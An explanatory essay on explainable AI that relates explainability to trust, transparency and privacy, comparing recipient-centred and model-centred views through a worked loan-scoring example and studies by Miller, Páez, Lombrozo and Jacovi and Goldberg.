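# Explainability as a psychological construct and its links to trust, transparency and privacy

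## What explainability, trust, transparency and privacy mean, and the claim that links them

Explainability is the degree to which someone can explain the outputs of an artificial intelligence (AI) system in a way that a given person can understand. If a bank's software turns down a loan application, for example, its explainability is the extent to which the applicant or the loan officer can learn why. The field that studies this problem is called explainable AI, or XAI. It grew quickly after 2010 along with machine learning, in which a program learns from data how to produce its outputs instead of following a procedure written by a person.

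In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Vilone and Longo (2020) reviewed about 350 papers from this field and concluded that explainability is hard to formalise (define exactly) and operationalise (turn into something researchers can observe and count) for three reasons. First, researchers do not agree on what an explanation is, or on which properties make one effective, especially for non-experts. Second, explainability is a construct "borrowed from Psychology, since it is strictly connected to humans", and it is tied to other constructs such as trust, transparency and privacy. Third, people use the concept in several fields, including physics, mathematics, the social sciences and medicine.

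There is plenty of evidence for this disagreement. Vilone and Longo's own list of notions connected with explainability has more than thirty entries, and some of them conflict. Persuasiveness, the capacity to convince users to take certain actions, can conflict with soundness, the extent to which an explanation is truthful about the system, because a false explanation can still persuade. Islam, Eberle and Ghafoor (2019), in *Towards Quantification of Explainability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, had also found no consensus on how to define, quantify or formalise explainability.

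Use in many fields is a weaker reason why a concept is hard to pin down. It causes difficulty only if researchers import several of the concept's meanings at once. Engineers and psychologists both use the term "stress", for example, and engineers measure their kind without much trouble.

Of the three claims, the one about psychology is the most interesting and the least supported by the review. Vilone and Longo searched for papers on explainable AI and excluded work from philosophy and psychology that discussed explainability outside computer science, so the 350 papers could not show where the concept came from. The claim is a judgement, and its plausibility depends on what a construct is.

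### Constructs and how researchers measure them

In psychology, a construct is a quality that researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from indicators. Intelligence and anxiety are examples. To operationalise anxiety, a psychologist might use a questionnaire score, heart rate before an examination, or the number of times a person avoids a crowded room. These indicators can disagree, as when a person reports feeling calm while their heart races. Psychologists therefore examine each measure's construct validity, the degree to which it captures the construct it is intended to measure.

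Possible indicators of explainability include the number of rules in a model, how clear people say they find an explanation, and whether they can predict the model's output for a new case. Vilone and Longo describe a case in which two such indicators gave conflicting results. Researchers had often used a model's size as a proxy for its explainability, assuming that people understand small models more easily. In one user study, however, participants found some of the larger models more comprehensible because these gave them more of the information that mattered for the classification.

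### Telling the terms apart

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a common vocabulary for AI, ISO/IEC 22989, in 2022. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a page prepared for a working group of their joint committee on AI, collects its definitions along with some older ones. The 2022 vocabulary defines explainability as the property of an AI system to express the important factors behind its results "in a way that humans can understand". A later technical specification on explainability, ISO/IEC (2025), instead defines it as the property that enables "a given human audience" to understand the reasons for the system's behaviour.

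The change of wording matters because an explanation is given to a particular recipient rather than to "humans" in general. The same loan software may be easy to explain to the engineer who built it and nearly impossible to explain to the applicant. According to Vilone and Longo, the recipient should end up with a complete and correct mental model, an inner picture of how the system works that they can use to predict what it will do.

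Many writers use "interpretability" to mean the same thing. Vilone and Longo report that the AI community generally treats the two words as synonyms, while software engineers seem to prefer "understandability". Others distinguish between the terms. A 2020 ISO/IEC report on software testing, for example, reserved "interpretability" for understanding how the underlying technology works and "explainability" for understanding how the system reached a given result. The 2025 specification makes no such distinction, and its introduction acknowledges "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field.

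**Transparency** is the availability of information about a system to those with an interest in it, whether or not they understand it. The 2022 vocabulary defines a system's transparency similarly, and the information can cover its performance, limitations, data sources and its designers' choices. A bank that published the full code of its loan software on its website would be highly transparent, even though most applicants would not understand the code. A clerk who tells an applicant that her debts are too high gives an explanation but discloses very little.

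The line between transparency and explainability is not fixed, though. For organisations, as opposed to systems, the same vocabulary's definition of transparency does include communicating in an "understandable manner". In *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues compared seven standards, guidelines and laws, including the European Union's AI Act, and found that their transparency requirements differed considerably and their definitions were often vague. Vilone and Longo themselves describe transparency as the capacity of a method to explain how a system works even when it behaves unexpectedly, which is close to a definition of explainability. On that reading, the two constructs are linked by definition, but if transparency means only that information is available, whether it leads to understanding has to be tested by experiment.

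**Trust** is an attitude, a person's willingness to depend on a system when something is at stake. A 2020 ISO/IEC report defines it more narrowly, as the degree of confidence that a system will behave as intended. **Reliance** is the act of following the system's output, whatever the person feels about it. The two often go together but need not. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), a literature review, discusses "reliance without trust". For example, a loan officer with fifty files to clear by evening might think poorly of the software and follow it anyway. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) points out that people may also claim to trust a system and then behave as though they do not, and that workload, self-confidence and the risks of the task all affect what they do, so a questionnaire about trust is a poor guide to how people will act.

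Neither trust nor reliance is good in itself. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. Following it when it is wrong is over-reliance. Trust is warranted when the system's actual trustworthiness causes it, but it can easily have other causes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes a person who highly trusts a system because it agrees with them, without ever assessing its advice.

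**Privacy** means that information about people is protected and that they have a say in how others use it. ISO/IEC (2022) defines personal data broadly, as any information that someone can link to a person, even indirectly. Loan software typically learns from the records of earlier borrowers, so privacy concerns them as well as the applicant. Suppose the bank explains a refusal by pointing to a similar customer who failed to repay. The applicant may find that helpful, but the other customer has not agreed to be used as an example.

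Explainability is linked to trust, transparency and privacy in three rather different ways. Trust is a purpose of explaining, and Vilone and Longo call gaining it one of the principal reasons to produce an explanation. Transparency is a related concept that some definitions hardly distinguish from explainability. Privacy is mostly something that explaining might reduce, since data may contain sensitive information that nobody can publish without harming the people in it. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) also notes that more explainability sometimes reduces privacy. Researchers most often take the link to trust for granted. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023), a review of papers on AI ethics and trust, found a general assumption that explainability or transparency will "build trust", but unclear evidence about when either does.

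### From MYCIN to DARPA

People wanted machines that could explain their outputs before machine learning's current success. In the 1970s researchers built expert systems, programs that draw conclusions from knowledge supplied by human specialists. One of the best known, MYCIN, helped doctors with diagnosis and treatment. It used IF-THEN rules written by an expert and worked backwards from a possible conclusion to the facts that would support it. A doctor could ask in English why it had reached a conclusion, among other questions, and the program answered by retrieving the rules and facts it had used. Vilone and Longo call it probably the first method for explainability. Producing the explanations took little extra work because the rules were already in a form that a doctor could read.

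Machine learning systems lack that convenience. A neural network, a model made of many simple connected units, may contain millions of learned numbers, and listing them does not explain the model's output. In 2017 the US defence research agency DARPA began a four-year programme on the problem. Gunning's (2017) presentation of the programme, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, listed questions that a user would want to ask a system, including "Why did you do that?" and "When can I trust you?" The programme included work on the psychology of explanation as well as technical work, so the connection that Vilone and Longo later drew was already part of the field's best-known project.

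DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the agency's page on the programme, gives the goal as enabling users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. "Appropriately" matters because it means that an explanation that leads a user to trust a bad system less would count as a success. Some other sources omit the word. XAITK, the website for the programme's toolkit, describes the same goal as helping users to "better understand, trust, and effectively manage" such systems, and Vilone and Longo write of promoting trust in a system's outputs.

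### One refused loan, explained in three ways

Suppose that a bank scores each applicant with a formula in which income and debt are in thousands of euros:

score = 0.5 × income − debt

The bank approves a loan if the score is at least 10. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 15 scores 0.5 × 40 − 15 = 5, so the bank refuses. The formula is much simpler than a modern machine-learning model, but anyone can check an explanation against the true calculation.

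A *feature attribution* gives each input a share of the responsibility for the output. It compares the applicant with a baseline, and an obvious choice is the average applicant, who in this example has an income of 50, a debt of 10 and a score of 15.

| Input | This applicant | Average applicant | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 50 | 0.5 × (40 − 50) = −5 |
| Debt | 15 | 10 | −(15 − 10) = −5 |

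The two effects add up to −10, the difference between the applicant's score of 5 and the average of 15. Income and debt contribute equally to this gap, though their shares could change if she were compared with a different applicant. The attribution does not show her how to get the loan. Someone who read it quickly might conclude that she has to make up all ten points, when she needs only five more.

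A *counterfactual explanation* states what change in the input would have changed the output. With an income of 50 and the same debt, the applicant would have scored 25 − 15 = 10, and the bank would have approved the loan. A debt of 10 with the same income would also have been enough, since she would have scored 20 − 10 = 10. This form suits refused applicants, who tend to ask why the bank said no instead of yes. But many other changes would also have led to approval, such as an income of 44 with a debt of 12, so somebody has to choose which counterfactuals to show. The 2025 specification suggests choosing aspects that the recipient can control, and notes that an explanation may then favour comprehension over faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model computed.

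The third common form is a *written reason* from a language model, a program that generates text. Given the application and the refusal, the model might write that the applicant's debts are too large a share of her income. This is wrong, because the bank's formula subtracts debt from half of income and does not use the ratio. Her debts are 37.5 per cent of her income, but another applicant with an income of 80 and a debt of 30 has the same share, scores 40 − 30 = 10, and gets the loan. The written reason has plausibility, meaning that people find it convincing, but not faithfulness. Simple arithmetic exposes the error here, but a large neural network has no short formula to check the reason against.

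Which of these the bank should give the applicant depends on what explainability is, and the main views differ. One view is that explainability depends on a human mind, so an explanation succeeds only if its particular recipient comes to understand. Others treat it as a property of the model, whose workings are either open to inspection or closed, regardless of who is looking. People who put accountability first care about whether the applicant can contest the refusal and hold someone responsible for it. Others would rather rely on tested reliability, because a long record of correct decisions may be a better reason to depend on a system than an explanation of how it makes them.

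## The view that explainability depends on a human mind

People who hold this view start from the purpose of an explanation. Someone wants to know why something happened, and the explanation succeeds if they come to understand why.

Philosophers call this a pragmatic theory of explanation. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) contrasts it with non-pragmatic theories, on which an explanation is the correct answer to a question, and usually the only one. For a pragmatist, a correct answer can still be a bad explanation, because an explanation is pointless if the listener cannot understand it. Since people know different things, the same refusal can have several good explanations.

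If this view is right, explainability is a relation between a system, an explanation and a recipient, much as the difficulty of a Latin text depends partly on the reader. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) adopts a similar definition of explainability as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision.

### How people explain things to each other

Miller's 2019 paper in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* is the best-known statement of the view. He surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, because he thought AI researchers were relying on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. He and two colleagues had made the same complaint in *Explainable AI* (2017). They warned in its subtitle of "inmates running the asylum", meaning that the experts who understand a model best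 are badly placed to judge what would help a lay person.

Miller's main finding is that explanations are contrastive. People usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another that they expected, and Miller calls the expected event the foil. Suppose the refused applicant, who has an income of 40 and a debt of 15, has a neighbour with the same income and a debt of 8. The neighbour scores 0.5 × 40 − 8 = 12 and gets a loan. If the applicant asks why the bank refused her and not the neighbour, the answer is her debt. Now suppose the bank approved her last year, when she had the same debt but an income of 52, and so scored 26 − 15 = 11. If she asks why it refused her this time, the answer is her income. Both answers correctly explain the same refusal by the same formula.

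This makes explaining easier in one way, because a contrastive answer needs to cover only the causes that differ between the two cases. It also makes explaining harder, because people usually don't state the foil. A loan officer might guess it from the applicant's tone, but software has to ask or assume something. Miller suggests that a program could default to the normal case and compare the applicant with a typical successful one.

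Writers on explainable AI often treat contrastive and counterfactual explanations as the same thing, but they differ slightly. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, points out that "your debt is higher than your neighbour's" states a fact, whereas "with a debt of 10 you would have got the loan" describes a hypothetical change. Still, according to *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), Miller's point about contrast inspired many researchers to work on counterfactual explanations. Not everyone accepts that all why-questions have an unstated alternative, or foil. Miller cites two philosophers, Van Bouwel and Weber, who think that a person who is merely curious may want a full causal explanation.

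Explanations are also selective. A complete account of the refusal would include the formula, the threshold, the records of past borrowers, the applicant's salary, each of her debts and why she took them on. Nobody wants all of that, so people pick one or two causes, in fairly regular ways. They prefer unusual causes. Faulty seals seem to explain the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger better than oxygen in the atmosphere does, because oxygen is there at every launch. They also focus on deliberate actions. In one study that Miller describes, participants read about a man who came home late to find his wife unconscious, and she later died. Four things had delayed him. When asked which delay they would undo, participants overwhelmingly chose his decision to stop at a bar over delays he could not control, such as traffic.

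Suppose that 5,000 euros of the applicant's debt is a car loan that she took out last month. Without it, her debt would have been 10,000 euros, just low enough for approval. A loan officer would probably tell her that she was rejected because of the car loan, selecting that reason because the loan was recent and she chose to take it out. This explanation is true, but it leaves out her below-average income, which lowers her score by the same five points.

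Miller claims that explanations are social, meaning that they are part of a conversation in which the explainer takes account of what the other person already believes. If the applicant thinks that the bank subtracts debt from her whole income, she will expect a score of 40 − 15 = 25 and be baffled by the refusal. She needs to be told that the formula counts only half of her income. A loan officer who knows the formula but has misread her file needs a different explanation. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes a way to build this into robots. The robot bases its explanation on what the person believes about how the robot plans, and includes only the details relevant to correcting that belief.

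Finally, causes satisfy people more than probabilities do. Miller's example is a student who asks why they got only 50 per cent in an exam. Hearing that most students scored about 50 per cent will not satisfy them, though hearing why most students did so would be better. Similarly, telling the applicant that the bank refuses 80 per cent of people like her would not help her understand its decision. Miller's claim is that a statistic makes a poor explanation by itself, not that an explanation's truth is unimportant.

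Machine learning is hard to reconcile with this preference for causal explanations. Vilone and Longo note that models find associations in data and cannot guarantee that these are causal. The bank can truthfully say that the applicant's debt caused the refusal, because the formula subtracts it. But an applicant who is used to causal explanations may well take this to mean that debt causes people to miss their repayments, which the bank has not shown.

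### What it takes to understand

Miller's survey covers how people explain more than what it is to understand a machine. Páez argues that researchers should settle what understanding is first, since otherwise their explanations have no clear goal. Philosophers of science have traditionally required explanations to be true. Páez thinks this is impossible for a black box, a system whose internal workings people cannot follow. The field should aim for understanding instead, Páez argues, because understanding tolerates some falsehood. A subway map distorts the distances between stations, but passengers can rely on it if it shows the right lines, stations and intersections. Similarly, a short decision tree (a flow chart of simple questions) might help someone understand a neural network that it only approximates. Páez asks that such an approximation fit the original model well enough, come with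 a frank account of its limits, and be comprehensible to the intended user.

Páez's case for impossibility rests partly on the randomness in training a neural network, and that part seems weak. Once training is over, an engineer can usually trace every calculation the network performs. But the trace would be far too long for anyone to take in, which is enough for his purposes.

According to Páez, we can tell that someone understands something if they can say what would have happened had things been different. He describes a person who has often heard that greenhouse gases are warming the planet but could not say what a huge volcanic eruption would do to temperatures. This person knows why the earth is warming without understanding why. An applicant who hears only that her debts are too high is in a similar position. She can repeat the reason but, unlike someone who knows the formula, she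 cannot tell whether an income of 44 and a debt of 12 would be enough.

Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, define explainability as reasoning applied to transparent insights into a system, which a person interprets using background knowledge and in a particular context. In the loan example, the formula is the transparent insight. The applicant also needs background knowledge, such as that the amounts are in thousands of euros and whether a student loan counts as debt. She then has to reason from the formula to her own case. An explanation can fail at any of these points, and the definition helps to show which.

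Sokol and Flach treat understanding as a matter of degree. Someone who knows that flipping a switch turns on the light has a functional understanding of the circuit, and someone who can describe the current and the filament has a structural one. They think different audiences need different kinds. But Páez argues that settling for functional understanding means trusting the machine like an oracle, and that a person who has only learned which inputs go with which outputs cannot tell whether the pattern will hold when conditions change. He also doubts that trying out different inputs gives more than weak generalisations. A loan applicant who experimented with an online calculator might learn a lot about the formula near her own income but little about the rest of it. That may be enough for her to decide which debt to pay off, but a bank that intends to use the software through a recession needs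 more.

### Different recipients want different things

If explainability depends on the recipient, it matters who the recipients are. Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, distinguish five classes of people with a stake in a system and list nearly thirty things that they might want from it. Applied to the loan software, the scheme looks something like this:

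| Who | One thing they may want | What might help them |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officer (user) | A system that is easy to work with | The figures behind this refusal, shown beside the file |
| Applicant (affected party) | Fair treatment | How the bank treated people with similar finances |
| Engineer (developer) | To find errors | The full formula and the cases it gets wrong |
| Bank (deployer) | To comply with the law | A record of which inputs the software uses |
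| Regulator | Someone to hold accountable | Who set the threshold, and why |

In their model, a method of explaining provides information, which helps a person to understand, and this understanding affects whether they get what they want. The context influences both of the later steps. The other benefits of an explanation are therefore supposed to come through understanding. The model is useful for finding out why an explanation failed. For example, a loan officer may have understood it perfectly but had no time to use it.

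There is little evidence for the links in this chain. Langer and colleagues drew their list of wants from more than 100 publications, most of which merely claimed that explainability would deliver what people want. They also used common sense to assign some of the wants to classes of people.

*A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proposes judging explanation methods by the different purposes people have for them. A feature attribution, for instance, would be suitable only if it served the purpose for which somebody wanted the explanation. This is a sensible way to choose between methods, but it does not settle whose purpose should take priority when a bank wants applicants to accept refusals quietly and the applicants want to challenge them.

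### What the experiments found

The view draws heavily on psychology. In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) told students about an alien called Treda who had two symptoms. One disease could explain both symptoms, or two other diseases could explain one each. When the students had no information about how common the diseases were, 96 per cent preferred the single-disease explanation.

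That might be reasonable, since catching two diseases is usually less likely than catching one. Lombrozo therefore told another 144 students how many aliens had each disease, and in some groups the figures made the pair more likely. More students then chose the pair, but not as many as the figures warranted. Even when the pair was ten times as likely, 39 per cent still chose the single disease. The students behaved roughly as if they had begun with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of one cause and then adjusted for the figures. When the pair was twice as likely, for example, the odds would fall to 2 to 1 (4 × ½ = 2), so about 67 per cent would be expected to choose the single disease, and 67 per cent did.

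The preference could also distort what people remembered. In another experiment, participants watched a series of aliens test positive or negative and later estimated how common each disease was. In the group for which the pair of diseases was twice as likely as the single disease, participants who still chose the single disease estimated its frequency at 19 per cent on average, while the others estimated 8 per cent. The true figure was about 7 per cent.

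These were students reasoning about made-up diseases, and the preference for simple explanations has limits. When Lombrozo told participants how many aliens had both diseases, only 17 per cent chose the simpler but less likely explanation, compared with 61 per cent of those who had to work it out. A later study of 544 adults, *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, found that the preference was strong when the causes explained two independent effects, modest when two causes jointly produced one effect, and reversed in another arrangement. People do not always prefer the simplest explanation, but they may well be more satisfied when a bank blames a refusal on debt alone than when it blames debt and income together.

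People also overrate how much they understand. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked participants to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood the workings of 48 things such as zips and can openers. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them and rated their own understanding lower afterwards. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. Some of the fall could be statistical, because people who give an unusually high rating once tend to give a more ordinary one the next time. But the overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, which a general statistical effect would not obviously explain.

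One possible cause, as *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests, is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. The question "How does this work?" can mean either. An explanation does not necessarily remove the illusion of understanding and may strengthen it. According to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, learners seem particularly prone to overestimate their understanding when someone explains things to them.

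In a study published in 1978 by Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz, an experimenter asked to go ahead of people who were about to use a photocopier. When the experimenter had five pages to copy and gave no reason, 60 per cent agreed. Adding the empty reason "because I have to make copies" raised this to 93 per cent, almost the same as the 94 per cent who agreed when the experimenter claimed to be in a rush. With twenty pages, 24 per cent agreed with or without the empty reason, and 42 per cent agreed when the experimenter claimed to be in a rush. The study measured compliance rather than understanding, but it suggests that the form of an explanation can be enough when little is at stake. Researchers have since tested empty explanations with AI systems too.

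In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the researchers asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Because the pairs were identical, any differences in quality they cited could not have caused their choices. People can evidently give sincere, plausible explanations of their own choices that are wrong.

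### Feeling that one understands

These findings complicate the view that explainability should be measured by human understanding. If an explanation succeeds when its recipient feels that they understand, then a simple story with a single cause can succeed while leaving them wrong about the system. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009), a philosophical paper that draws on Keil's experiments, argues that the sense of understanding often does not match actual understanding, and that this may be true of scientists too. When computer scientists draw on psychology for how people explain things, they also adopt these biases.

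Miller is aware of the biases and partly wants to use them. He suggests that designers who want to build trust might give simplicity and agreement with people's existing beliefs as much weight as an explanation's likelihood, or more. He also says that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better if the goal is to get someone to act in a positive way. In such cases, he observes, the explainer wants to be trusted while the recipient wants to understand. This concession is dangerous because a bank that wanted fewer complaints would have an incentive to give plausible explanations that tell applicants little.

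Nisbett and Wilson's result raises a related problem about copying human explanations. Páez quotes researchers who generate "AI rationalizations", which are explanations in ordinary language like those a person might give. They reason that humans may lack access to their real reasons and make up plausible ones when pressed, and that we accept these anyway. This describes people accurately, but it is a poor argument for building machines that do the same. We accept human rationalisations largely because we have no alternative, whereas an engineer can often compare a program's explanation with what the program computed.

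Those who hold the view can reply that they mean actual understanding, not the feeling of it. Sokol and Flach want researchers to assess explanations by the understanding that the audience gains, and Páez wants objective understanding, which people show by correctly answering what-if questions. The bank could ask the refused applicant whether it would lend to someone with twice her debt and twice her income. If she has been told only that her debt was too high, she will probably say no. The correct answer is yes, since 0.5 × 80 − 30 = 10. Her mistake would show that the explanation had failed, even if she was satisfied with it.

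Miller reports such a test by Todd Kulesza and colleagues. Participants received song recommendations from a program, along with explanations that varied in soundness (whether they were correct) and completeness (whether they included all the causes). The researchers then asked participants why the program had recommended each song, to find out what mental models they had formed. Explanations that were both sound and complete produced the best mental models, although they took more effort to follow. Completeness helped more than soundness. Complete but partly incorrect explanations made the effort feel more worthwhile but reduced trust, so people's feelings about the system did not rise and fall with what they learned.

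The reply is good, and it changes the role of psychology in this view. Psychology supplies a way to test what people have learned, and the biases become things to correct for. Lombrozo's last experiment suggests that such correction is possible, because most people gave up the simpler explanation once they had the crucial number. But nobody can determine a system's explainability from its design. Someone has to test it with each kind of recipient, and decide which questions to ask and how many right answers are enough. Those decisions reintroduce some of the subjectivity that the test was meant to remove.

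### From people to machines

Most of Miller's evidence comes from people explaining everyday events and human behaviour. He argues that it should carry over to artificial agents because people assign them human-like traits, and so will expect them to explain themselves as humans do. Vilone and Longo similarly report that users find a system more human-like when it gives causal explanations. Some direct evidence supports the point about contrast. In user studies of software that responds to its surroundings, Brian Lim and Anind Dey found that people commonly asked questions of the form "Why not ...?".

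However, a tendency to treat machines like people might mislead. When a friend says that she refused to lend you money because you still owe her some, you can fill in the rest from what you know about friends and money. Loan software shares no such background with an applicant, and an applicant who fills the gaps in the same way will credit the software with considerations that play no part in its formula. In *From Micro-Cognition to Self-Construction*, a review of psychological theories in the study of how people use computers, Bie, Wang and Long (2026) conclude that it is still debated whether theories about how people deal with each other also apply to how they deal with machines. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* raises the further worry that people may mistake a shallow explanation from an AI system for a deep one because they credit the source with more knowledge than it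 has.

Studies of machine explanations have had mixed results. Páez describes one in which 51 business students solved credit-scoring problems using different representations of a model. The students were more accurate, faster and more confident with decision tables than with trees or rules. Páez thinks this study is of limited use because the formats were extremely simple and the participants were all graduate business students. In another study, 100 non-experts found trees easier to understand than lists of rules. An experiment with 390 participants challenged the idea that people more readily accept simpler sets of rules, so Lombrozo's result may not carry over straightforwardly to machine explanations.

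What different recipients prefer is therefore still mostly conjecture, and existing definitions do not help much. The survey *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) quotes one that calls for "non-technical terms", which would be of little use to an engineer looking for a mistake in the code.

Some recipients may not want an explanation at all. Bie and colleagues note that a standard theory of motivation emphasises people's need for autonomy, but that it is unclear whether people who work with AI always want to make decisions themselves or would sometimes prefer to delegate them. Páez similarly allows that users of film and book recommendations can be content with accurate suggestions and have little to gain from learning how the system produced them. Applicants who are refused a loan ask for an explanation because the decision affects them much more than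 a poor film recommendation would.

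## The view that explainability is a property of the model

Others hold that explainability is a property of the model, because whether an explanation is true of a model does not depend on who hears it. A bank's formula that subtracts debt from half of income, for example, does so whatever applicants believe. If that is right, researchers can define and check the core of explainability without drawing on psychology, just as a surveyor can check a map's accuracy without asking whether travellers find it clear.

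The best argument for the view is that its opponents' own tests of what recipients have learned rely on facts about the model that don't involve recipients. When the bank asks the refused applicant a what-if question, it can mark her answer only because it can run the formula. Any test of understanding needs correct answers, and these come from the model.

One can even rank types of model by interpretability without considering who receives the explanation. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) measures interpretability by how much computation it takes to answer questions about a model's outputs, such as how small a change in the input would alter them. Under standard assumptions, the answers are harder to compute for neural networks than for simple linear models, which fits the common opinion that neural networks are opaque. The paper presents this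 measure only as a formal notion that correlates with a subjective one, not as the right definition of interpretability.

### Why approval is a poor test

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers should evaluate faithfulness separately from plausibility. They found that many papers on language-processing systems confused the two or did not say which they were measuring. Some systems, for example, learn to write explanations by imitating ones that people wrote. These explanations tend to sound convincing, but the training does nothing to make them reflect what the model computed.

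Their example of the danger is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the judge wrongly believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because an obviously bad one would at least make the judge cautious.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality. They reason that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model that well would not need the explanation. This is slightly overstated, since a person who cannot follow a whole model can still check one claim about it by changing an input and watching the output. Even then, the person's approval of the explanation adds nothing to the evidence from the experiment.

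They also warn against judging faithfulness by whether explanations help people make better decisions. They imagine a system that is supposed to highlight the words that mattered to its output, but instead highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust outputs explained by punctuation marks, and so would do better with the system than without it, even though every explanation would be false.

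One alternative they describe is erasure, in which researchers remove the parts of the input that an explanation ranks as most important and check whether the output changes. In a version of this test for the loan, replacing the applicant's debt with the average turns the refusal into an approval, so an explanation that names her debt passes.

However, Jacovi and Goldberg do not think any explanation will pass every such test. An explanation simplifies the model, so it loses information and will be wrong about some inputs. They call for grading faithfulness by degree instead, so that researchers can say when a method is "sufficiently faithful to be useful in practice".

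### Explaining without being understood

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that explaining something is different from getting somebody to understand it, and that the common worry that a model can become too complicated to explain confuses the two.

Erasmus and colleagues apply four accounts of explanation from the philosophy of science. Under the account Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim set out in 1948, we explain an event by deducing it from a law and some facts. For example, we can explain why a steel ball rolls across a table by citing the law that magnetic fields attract ferrous metals and the fact that somebody has brought a magnet close. Adding the friction of the table, the exact distance of the magnet and the detailed laws of motion would make the explanation harder to understand, but it would still be an explanation because the conclusion would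 still follow from the premises. Erasmus and colleagues argue similarly for explanations that cite statistical laws, causal processes, or mechanisms made of interacting parts.

The main example is a neural network with 18 layers that classifies the density of breast tissue in mammograms. In a clinic, it agreed with experts 90 per cent of the time. If it classifies an image as dense, somebody could write down the numbers that encode the image, every weight in the network, and the rule that the network outputs the most probable class, and deduce the result from them. This explains the classification in the same way as the magnet explains the rolling ball, but at enormous length. Other accounts of explanation suit other questions. For instance, the network's training on 41,479 mammograms helps to explain why it is usually accurate.

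Erasmus and colleagues agree that understanding depends partly on the person, but they don't agree that something has to produce understanding to count as an explanation. They use "interpretation" to mean turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. For example, a physicist can restrict the law of gravitation to pairs of objects that include the earth, which gives a simpler law that covers fewer cases. Explaining one loan decision instead of the whole formula is similar.

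The mammogram example counts against Páez's claim that traditional explanations of black boxes are impossible. But if complexity never makes anything less explainable, as Erasmus and colleagues hold, then the loan formula and the mammogram network are equally explainable, and "explainable" no longer describes the difference that worried people. Erasmus and colleagues would call that a difference in understandability, so their dispute with those who put the recipient first is partly about words.

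They also say that nobody can understand a thing without having an explanation of it, which may be too strong. According to *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026), a person can partly understand a domain just by grasping how things in it are connected. An applicant who has noticed that the bank refuses people with high debts more often has some grasp of its behaviour, even if she has no idea why it refuses people.

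### Proving an explanation

If an explanation can be true of a model, it should sometimes be possible to prove that it is. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) surveys research that attempts such proofs. Marques-Silva criticises the most popular methods for offering no guarantees, and cites an explanation that fitted both a declined loan application and an approved one.

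Logic-based methods look for a set of features that guarantees the output whatever the values of the others. Write κ for the model and v for the applicant's own values. A set of features S guarantees the decision if the following holds for every possible input x:

if x has the same values as v for all the features in S, then κ(x) = κ(v)

Researchers call S an abductive explanation if no smaller part of it gives the same guarantee (*A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems*, 2021).

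To check "every possible input", somebody has to state the range of each feature. The check is easy for the refused applicant, who has an income of 40 and a debt of 15, because a higher income never lowers the score and a higher debt never raises it. It only requires fixing one of her figures, giving the other its most favourable value, and seeing whether the score reaches 10.

| Range of incomes | Range of debts | Best score with a debt of 15 | Best score with an income of 40 | What guarantees refusal |
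|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 45 | 0 to 30 | 22.5 − 15 = 7.5 | 20 − 0 = 20 | Her debt |
| 20 to 100 | 12 to 30 | 50 − 15 = 35 | 20 − 12 = 8 | Her income |
| 20 to 100 | 0 to 30 | 50 − 15 = 35 | 20 − 0 = 20 | Both together |

The narrow range of incomes might fit a loan for people early in their careers, and the minimum debt of 12 might fit a loan for people who want to combine several existing debts. The formula, the applicant and the refusal are the same in every row, but the explanation changes.

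With the widest ranges, the explanation repeats her whole application. It is correct, but she learns very little from it. Marques-Silva also describes "why not?" explanations, which are minimal sets of features that could change the output if their values changed. With the widest ranges there are two, her income alone and her debt alone, and she would probably find them more useful.

Proof can also catch mistakes that people make with very simple models. One of Marques-Silva's examples is a list of rules for deciding whether an animal is a dolphin. If it has gills, the answer is no. Otherwise, if it has many teeth, the answer is yes. Otherwise, if its length is 4, the answer is no, and in all other cases it is yes. An animal with no gills, few teeth and a length of 5 therefore gets a "yes". Someone who reads down the list will probably explain that answer by all three facts, but the teeth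 are irrelevant, because the answer would also have been yes if the animal had many. Marques-Silva concludes that even models called interpretable need explanations of this kind.

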